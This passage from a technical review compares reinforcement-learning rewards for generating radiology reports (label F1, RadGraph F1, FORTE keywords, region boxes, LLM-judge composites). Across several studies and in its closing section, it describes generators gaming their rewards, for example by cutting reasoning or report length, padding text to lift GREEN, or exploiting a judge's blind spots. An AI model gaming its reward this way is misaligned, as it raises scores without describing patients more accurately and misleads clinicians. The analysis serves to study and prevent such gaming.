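In *CLARIFID*, Lee, Yoon and Lim (2025) trained a generator that writes the Findings and then the Impression, and used the label F1 of the Impression alone as the reward. They trained it with PPO, an older method than GRPO that uses a second neural network to estimate the expected reward, and kept a KL penalty with $\beta$ = 0.05. In the last row of the table, they also prevented the generator from starting the Impression until it had written about ten sentences of Findings.

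| Version | Findings F1 | Impression F1 | BLEU-1 | BLEU-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 0.493 | 0.416 | 0.276 | 0.062 |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.507 | 0.479 | 0.234 | 0.053 |
| With longer Findings | 0.525 | 0.487 | 0.329 | 0.075 |

As in DEER, label F1 rose and BLEU-4 fell, but BLEU-4 fell much less here. Both BLEU scores recovered without further training when the generator had to write longer reports. This suggests that the reports had been too short, since BLEU penalizes short texts. The recovery doesn't show that reinforcement learning had shortened them, because Lee and colleagues didn't test the same length requirement on the supervised model.

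They also checked whether the two sections agreed. The share of positive labels in the Impression that also appeared in the Findings rose from 0.508 to 0.616. This is a useful improvement, but the check, like the reward, compares only finding labels, so a report with a right effusion in the Findings and a left one in the Impression would pass.

The evidence that a label reward can shorten text is more direct in the work of Myronenko and colleagues, who are mostly from NVIDIA. Their model first writes out its reasoning about the image and then lists the CheXpert observations it considers present. If $P$ is this list and $R$ the list of correct labels, the main reward is

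$$\frac{|P \cap R|}{|P \cup R|},$$

the number of labels in both lists divided by the number in either. With three correct labels, an answer that names two of them and one wrong label scores 2/4 = 0.5. The reasoning has no effect on this number, so the model could place an effusion on either side.

The model quickly learned to cut its reasoning short once it had the right list, leaving out normal observations about the airways, bones and heart. Myronenko and colleagues then penalized outputs under 400 tokens (words or parts of words), subtracting 0.5 for an output of 200 tokens. The penalty keeps the text long but doesn't make its details correct, since a long description of the wrong lung also avoids it. More detailed rewards can also shorten reports. *Enhancing Radiology Report Generation and Visual Grounding using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that training with RadGraph F1 led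 to very short reports and improved only RadGraph F1.

The NVIDIA study also provides the best evidence that a label reward improves detection. Radiologists had labeled its 518 test X-rays by hand, so the model couldn't score well by exploiting an automatic labeler's mistakes. Macro F1 rose from 0.497 after supervised training to 0.600 after reinforcement learning.

Two radiologists then used the model on ten X-rays. A list of labels saved them almost no time, because they still had to look at the image again to locate and describe each finding. With the full text, the average time for an abnormal exam fell from about 5.5 to 2.5 minutes, although they had already read the same exams without help. They rated the text's key observations as mostly correct, about 4.5 out of 5 on average, so the descriptions were still usable after training with a label reward and no KL penalty. The radiologists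 didn't rate the supervised version, so reinforcement learning could still have made the descriptions somewhat better or worse.

### Label rewards combined with others

In two studies, adding a label reward to an existing reward barely lowered other scores, which suggests that a label reward does not necessarily damage the rest of the report.

*Precision Recall Controllable Radiology Report Generation* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) started with a reward that combined three measures of word overlap, then added the precision and recall of the finding labels, which made up 90% of the new reward. Label F1 rose from 0.459 to 0.571, while BLEU-4 and ROUGE-L changed little (from 0.153 to 0.159 and from 0.339 to 0.333). Even a small share of word overlap in the reward seems to have been enough to keep the radiologists' wording. This agrees with DEER, where BLEU-4 recovered once BLEU-2 was part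 of the reward.

Zhang and colleagues made a similar comparison on IU-Xray, a small public dataset, starting with RadGraph F1 and RaTEScore as rewards. RaTEScore compares the medical terms in two reports by their embeddings, so it tolerates synonyms. With only these two rewards, macro label F1 fell from 5.3 to 3.6 out of 100. Adding micro label F1 to the reward raised macro label F1 to 6.1. RadGraph F1, RaTEScore and GREEN all dropped, but they call the drops quite small compared with the gain.

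The result is evidence that label rewards and detail don't always conflict. It is weaker evidence about a label reward used alone, which Zhang and colleagues didn't test, because the two finer metrics were still part of the reward and could have preserved some of the details. The generator was also missing most kinds of abnormality, as its very low label scores show.

The combined reward did no visible harm on MIMIC-CXR either. Micro label F1 rose from 0.514 with supervised training to 0.547, while RadGraph F1 went from 0.294 to 0.296 and GREEN from 0.358 to 0.363. Huang and colleagues also add RadGraph F1 to their label rewards, because the labels cover only a fixed set of observations. None of these scores measures side or severity errors separately, so a modest rise in wrong-side errors could go unnoticed.

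EditGRPO, the main method of Zhang and colleagues, can reinforce details that the reward doesn't measure. Half the reports in each group are generated, and the other half are copies that a program has edited using the reference report. If a generated report omits an effusion, the program can add the radiologist's sentence about it. The edited copy then earns a higher label reward, and training reinforces the whole sentence, including details such as "moderate" and "right."

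This approach may help less with wrong details in findings that the generator already reports. The program looks for terms that are missing, unsupported, or marked as present in one report and absent in the other. It treats terms with similar embeddings as the same, so it may leave a left effusion unchanged when the reference has a right one. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the editing may also handle differences in severity poorly.

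## Rewards that include location, severity and other detail

A reward that depends on the side of a finding can reinforce a correct report more strongly than one with the wrong side. In the earlier example of four sampled reports, the reference has a moderate right effusion. Report 1 gives the correct side, reports 2 and 3 put the effusion on the left, and report 4 doesn't mention it. The table shows each report's advantage in GRPO under four possible rewards.

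| Reward | Report 1 | Reports 2 and 3 | Report 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label F1 | +0.58 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| RadGraph F1, simple | +1.00 | +0.33 | −1.67 |
| CRIMSON, wrong side as one error | +1.41 | 0.00 | −1.41 |
| Finding patterns, including side | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |

RadGraph F1 still reinforces reports that name the wrong side, but a third as strongly as the correct report. The strictest reward discourages these reports, but no more than it discourages reports that omit the effusion.

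A finer reward also helps when every report mentions the effusion. If two reports place it on the right and two on the left, label F1 gives all four an advantage of 0, while RadGraph F1 gives +1 to the two with the correct side and −1 to the other two. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, so the advantages are the same even for reports with twenty entities, where the rewards are 1 and 0.95. This assumes the reports differ only in the side, but normally their descriptions of the heart and lungs differ too, and those differences can affect the advantages more than the side does.

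Several groups have trained generators with rewards of this kind, but most reported only overall scores, which can rise while accuracy on one type of detail falls.

### Keywords for degree and location

The clearest comparison concerns CT. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Astra*, trained a generator on chest and abdominal CT scans from five public datasets, then compared several rewards for reinforcement learning. Their own reward adapts FORTE, a metric that looks for four kinds of keyword:

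- Degree covers size, intensity and quantity, with words such as "mild," "enlarged" and "multiple."
- Landmark covers anatomical location.
- Feature covers the visible abnormality, such as "thickening."
- Impression covers the diagnosis, such as "pancreatitis."

Astra's reports go through the body in a fixed order, with ten regions for the chest and 13 for the abdomen. For each region, a program collects the keywords from the candidate and the reference, treats listed synonyms as equal, and scores each kind of keyword. If $d_g$, $l_g$, $f_g$ and $i_g$ are the four scores for region $g$, and there are $G$ regions, the reward is

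$$r = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{g=1}^{G}\frac{d_g + l_g + f_g + i_g}{4}.$$

A report that gets stuck repeating itself receives 0.

Working region by region fixes a fault in the original FORTE, which paired sentences and could match a liver cyst in the reference with a kidney cyst in the candidate. But the program still doesn't connect keywords to individual findings. "Small left and large right effusions" has the same keywords as "large left and small right effusions," and both effusions belong to the same region, so the two phrases would match perfectly. The program probably misses measurements too, because the published examples of Degree are all words rather than numbers.

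The table shows results on 1,564 CT-RATE scans. Label F1 is the micro F1 for the 18 CT-RATE abnormalities, and the word-overlap reward averages BLEU-4, ROUGE-L and METEOR, which also matches synonyms.

| Reward | Label F1 | Degree | Landmark | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (supervised only) | 0.510 | 0.390 | 0.496 | 0.416 |
| Labels (RadBERT) | 0.547 | 0.367 | 0.481 | 0.392 |
| Word overlap | 0.531 | 0.425 | 0.543 | 0.450 |
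| RaTEScore | 0.538 | 0.399 | 0.546 | 0.355 |
| FORTE, original keywords | 0.499 | 0.423 | 0.523 | 0.421 |
| FORTE, Astra's version | 0.548 | 0.455 | 0.560 | 0.417 |

The label reward raised label F1 by 0.037 but lowered Degree by 0.023. The 95% confidence intervals for Degree before and after don't overlap. Landmark also fell, but its intervals overlap. Feature and Impression rose enough to keep the overall FORTE score at 0.402, so the overall score doesn't show these declines.

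This is the most direct evidence that a label reward can worsen descriptions of severity, but it isn't conclusive. Degree also covers words such as "multiple," and the trained generator reports more findings than it did before training, so the additional ones may be harder to describe.

Comparing two of the trained generators largely avoids that second problem. In this experiment, using a more detailed reward did not reduce label detection. The generators trained with the label reward and with Astra's version of FORTE had almost the same precision on the 18 labels (0.557 for both) and almost the same recall (0.538 and 0.540). But Degree was 0.367 with the label reward and 0.455 with FORTE.

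The FORTE reward has an unfair advantage in this comparison because FORTE is also the evaluation metric, so some of the gap may come from the model learning which keywords count. But keyword learning alone is unlikely to explain the result, because the word-overlap reward has no such advantage and also clearly beat the label reward on both Degree and Landmark.

The choice of keywords mattered a lot. Wang and colleagues had a language model extract terms from 90,678 reports, and two clinicians helped filter and group those terms into a new list. With the original, shorter list, label F1 ended slightly lower than it started. After training with the new list, Degree and Landmark rose on all six external datasets, but the researchers didn't test the label reward on those datasets. The comparison of rewards didn't score side separately.

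### RadGraph F1 as the only reward

RadGraph F1 registers sides and severities without a keyword list, so it seems like a good replacement for label F1. *Enhancing Radiology Report Generation and Visual Grounding using Reinforcement Learning* tested it as a reward on RadVLM, a chest X-ray model, alongside BERTScore, GLEU (a relative of BLEU) and RadCliQ. RadCliQ combines several metrics, including BERTScore, RadGraph F1 and CheXbert label similarity.

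| Reward | RadGraph F1 | Label F1 (micro) | GREEN | Characters per report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (supervised only) | 0.190 | 0.490 | 0.291 | 207 |
| RadGraph F1 | 0.201 | 0.341 | 0.235 | 93 |
| BERTScore | 0.239 | 0.565 | 0.331 | 206 |
| GLEU | 0.253 | 0.560 | 0.337 | 209 |
| RadCliQ | 0.258 | 0.570 | 0.327 | 171 |

Using RadGraph F1 as the reward cut the length of the reports by more than half and greatly lowered label F1. Strangely, it also produced the lowest RadGraph F1 of the four rewards. This is partly because the reward used the complete variant of the metric and the table shows the partial one, so the complete score may have risen by more than 0.011.

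The formula for F1 doesn't explain why the reports became so short. If $m$ of the candidate's $c$ entities match and the reference has $n$ entities, then $F_1 = 2m/(c+n)$. Adding one more entity, with probability $p$ of matching, raises the expected score when

$$p > \frac{m}{c+n} = \frac{F_1}{2}.$$

At an F1 of 0.2, any entity with more than a 10% chance of being right is worth including. The threshold can't exceed 50%, so this reward never favors leaving out a side that is more likely right than wrong. A generator that followed these incentives perfectly would write more and guess at details.

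The training method may be the cause instead. RadVLM's training averaged over the words in each report, which can favor short reports. In REVA-PO, Guo and colleagues also used RadGraph F1 as a reward but gave every word in a group of reports equal weight, and label F1 and BLEU-4 both rose slightly. The two studies differ in many other ways, so this is only a plausible guess.

RadGraph F1 worked well as one component of the RadCliQ reward. Optimizing that reward also improved the GREEN score, which was not part of it. GREEN counts location and severity errors, but the study reports only the overall score, so we can't tell whether those errors became rarer.

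### Rewards for image regions

Another approach is to train the generator to locate anatomical regions before it writes the report. In *Enhancing Visual Reasoning in Chest X-Ray Report Generation Using Reinforcement Learning* (Musinguzi, Katumba and Mitra, 2026), the model first lists the regions, each with a box on the image and a short description. The correct boxes and descriptions come from Chest ImaGenome, a dataset that links phrases in MIMIC-CXR reports to regions of the X-ray.

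The spatial reward is the average overlap (IoU) between the model's boxes and the correct ones, matched by region name. A missing region counts as 0. The factual reward is the RadGraph F1 between the two descriptions of a region, and it counts only if the box is roughly right:

$$R = R_{\text{spatial}} + \mathbf{1}[\text{IoU} > 0.25]\,R_{\text{factual}},$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise.

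This checks the side of a finding more strictly than RadGraph F1 on the whole report. If the model lists an effusion under the left lung and the reference lists it under the right, the descriptions of both lungs are wrong, and the word "right" in a correct statement elsewhere in the report can't count as a match.

Musinguzi and colleagues tried each reward separately, using a quarter of the training data.

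| Rewards used | RadGraph F1 | BLEU-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.212 | 0.054 |
| Factual only | 0.203 | 0.047 |
| Spatial only | 0.207 | 0.066 |
| Both | 0.237 | 0.079 |

With the spatial reward alone, the model placed its boxes correctly but wrote identical findings for different regions. The spatial reward ignores the descriptions, much as label F1 ignores location, so training did not penalize inaccurate ones. Musinguzi and colleagues call the spatial-only version competitive with the full reward, but its RadGraph F1 is lower than that of the version trained with neither reward.

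They also conclude that the factual reward alone teaches the model to attach correct findings to the wrong regions. The evidence for this is weak, because the published scores for the run with only that reward are the same on all five metrics as those for a run in another experiment, which kept both rewards and set the IoU threshold to 0. Two different setups are very unlikely to produce the same five numbers to two decimal places, so one of the rows is probably mislabeled.

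In a further comparison, rewarding only the final report gave a RadGraph F1 of 0.210, rewarding only the list of regions gave 0.232, and rewarding both gave 0.279. The model rewarded only for the list of regions tended to write "There is a left pleural effusion" and "There is a right pleural effusion" where the reference had "bilateral", so its lower score partly reflects harmless wording. These are all overall scores. The results don't include a count of findings listed under the wrong region, though the model's lists would make this easy to calculate.

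Huang and colleagues combined the same idea with label rewards in ARIVE, which inspects parts of the image one at a time before it writes the report. Its reward has four parts: the overlap of its boxes with the correct regions, the label F1 of its reasoning, the label F1 of its report, and RadGraph F1. The box and label parts give extra weight to rare regions and observations.

Each part of the reward is standardized within the group before averaging, which matters for side errors. If every report in a group has the correct labels, the label parts contribute nothing, but the RadGraph part can still separate "right" from "left" at full strength.

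They then removed one part at a time and scored the reports on MIMIC-ABN, a subset of MIMIC-CXR limited to abnormal findings. They measured box overlap on 142 of the test images.

| Part removed | Label F1 (micro) | RadGraph F1 | Box overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.545 | 0.207 | 0.474 |
| Boxes | 0.539 | 0.196 | 0.455 |
| Labels of the reasoning | 0.539 | 0.211 | 0.479 |
| Labels of the report | 0.526 | 0.212 | 0.493 |
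| RadGraph F1 | 0.542 | 0.200 | 0.477 |

Removing either label reward slightly raised RadGraph F1 and box overlap, so label agreement may compete with detail when both are in the reward. But the confidence interval for the full version's RadGraph F1 runs from 0.192 to 0.222, so all the differences in RadGraph F1 between versions could be due to chance.

On the full MIMIC-CXR test set, reinforcement learning raised ARIVE's GREEN score from 0.320 to 0.360. A simpler model that Huang and colleagues trained to write reports without reasoning scored 0.335, so more than a third of the gain offset the drop in score from adding the reasoning step.

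ARIVE comes closer than most to measuring location separately. For the right upper part of the lung, which has few training examples, reinforcement learning raised the F1 for choosing the correct region to inspect from 0.083 to 0.226. This score covers only the inspection step, so the finished report could still give the wrong location. Reported distances can also differ from the radiologist's. In one published example, ARIVE puts the tip of a breathing tube 4 cm above the carina, while the radiologist puts it at 5.3 cm.

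### Composite rewards

The remaining systems add up several metrics, some of which rely on a language model as judge. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling medical imaging report generation with multimodal reinforcement learning*, trained UniRG-CXR in two steps. The first uses the reward

$$0.370\,\text{BERTScore} + 0.253\,\text{SembScore} + 0.377\,\text{RadGraph F1}.$$

SembScore is the cosine similarity between the CheXbert label vectors of the two reports, so a quarter of the weight is on a score that doesn't measure side or size. The second step adds CheXprompt, which uses a language model to count the clinical errors in a report. If there are $k$ errors, this part of the reward is $1/(k+1)$, and it has a weight of 0.5.

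The second step can penalize a wrong side much more heavily than the first. In a report with 28 entities, one wrong side lowers a simple RadGraph F1 by about 0.036, which lowers the reward in the first step by 0.377 × 0.036 ≈ 0.013. If the judge counts the wrong side as the only error, the second step lowers the reward by another 0.5 × (1 − 1/2) = 0.25. If the report already has four other errors, that additional loss is only 0.5 × (1/5 − 1/6) ≈ 0.017. The reward therefore changes most when the last error in a nearly perfect report is removed, and a weak generator rarely writes such reports.

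The number of errors per report fell steadily during training when the reward included CheXprompt, but fluctuated without consistent improvement when it didn't. CheXprompt counted the errors in both cases, so part of the drop could be errors that it no longer detected.

Liu and colleagues also had four radiologists review reports by UniRG-CXR and three other models. UniRG-CXR averaged 2.49 errors per report, compared with 2.58 for GPT-5 and 3.11 for MedVersa, an earlier radiology model. The radiologists sorted the clinically significant errors into false predictions (0.29 per report for UniRG-CXR) and omissions (0.88). An effusion reported on the wrong side could count as a false prediction, an omission, or both. The radiologists didn't review reports by the version of UniRG-CXR that preceded reinforcement learning, so their results can't show what the rewards changed.

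CARE-X, the model that Ranjit and colleagues also tested on misplaced tubes, was trained with a reward for reports that combines BERTScore, RadGraph F1 and, from the start, the judge GREEN. Training also included questions about the image, some of them about location, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Correct text elsewhere cannot offset a wrong answer in this second reward. However, a model that answers such questions correctly may still write the wrong side in a full report.

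Ranjit and colleagues also evaluated the trained model with CRIMSON, a metric they had kept out of the reward, and its score improved there too. This is better evidence than a higher score on the rewarded metrics. But CRIMSON also counts missed and false findings, so the gain could come entirely from detecting more findings.

RadHiera, another reinforcement learning method for report generation, has a "severity-aware" reward that gives more weight to dangerous conditions. "Severity" in that name means what this report calls clinical significance. The reward doesn't check whether a report calls a finding small or large. It would penalize a generator more for missing a pneumothorax than for missing a minor abnormality, but it wouldn't penalize the generator for calling a large pneumothorax small.

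### New ways to score well

A more detailed reward leaves fewer errors unpenalized. But training still pushes the model toward whatever text scores highest, and a more complicated reward gives it more ways to raise the score without describing the patient better.

Report length is the best-documented example. *CheXalign* (Hein, Chen and colleagues, 2024) used automatic metrics to pick the better of two generated reports, then trained chest X-ray models to prefer reports like the chosen ones. Using GREEN as the metric favored longer reports, probably because correct normal findings raise a GREEN score even when the report still contains a serious error.

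RadVLM's reports became shorter when RadGraph F1 was the reward and longer when GREEN was. Combining metrics can help because a trick that raises one score may lower another. The success of RadCliQ, a composite metric, in the RadVLM study is consistent with this, and Liu and colleagues found that their combined reward gave more balanced gains than any single metric. They also added a KL penalty in the second step to stop the generator from over-optimizing the judge's score.

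Combining metrics doesn't help with errors that none of them detect. If a language model judge tends to accept "left lower lobe" for "left upper lobe," and changing a single word barely affects the other parts of the reward, training can make that substitution more common with little change in the total reward.

Label F1 covers only fourteen labels, so anyone can tell in advance what it will miss. The errors a judge misses depend on the model, the prompt and the wording of the report, and nobody has a list of them. Researchers who train with a judge can look for these errors by counting wrong sides, sizes and positions before and after training, using a method that was not part of the reward.
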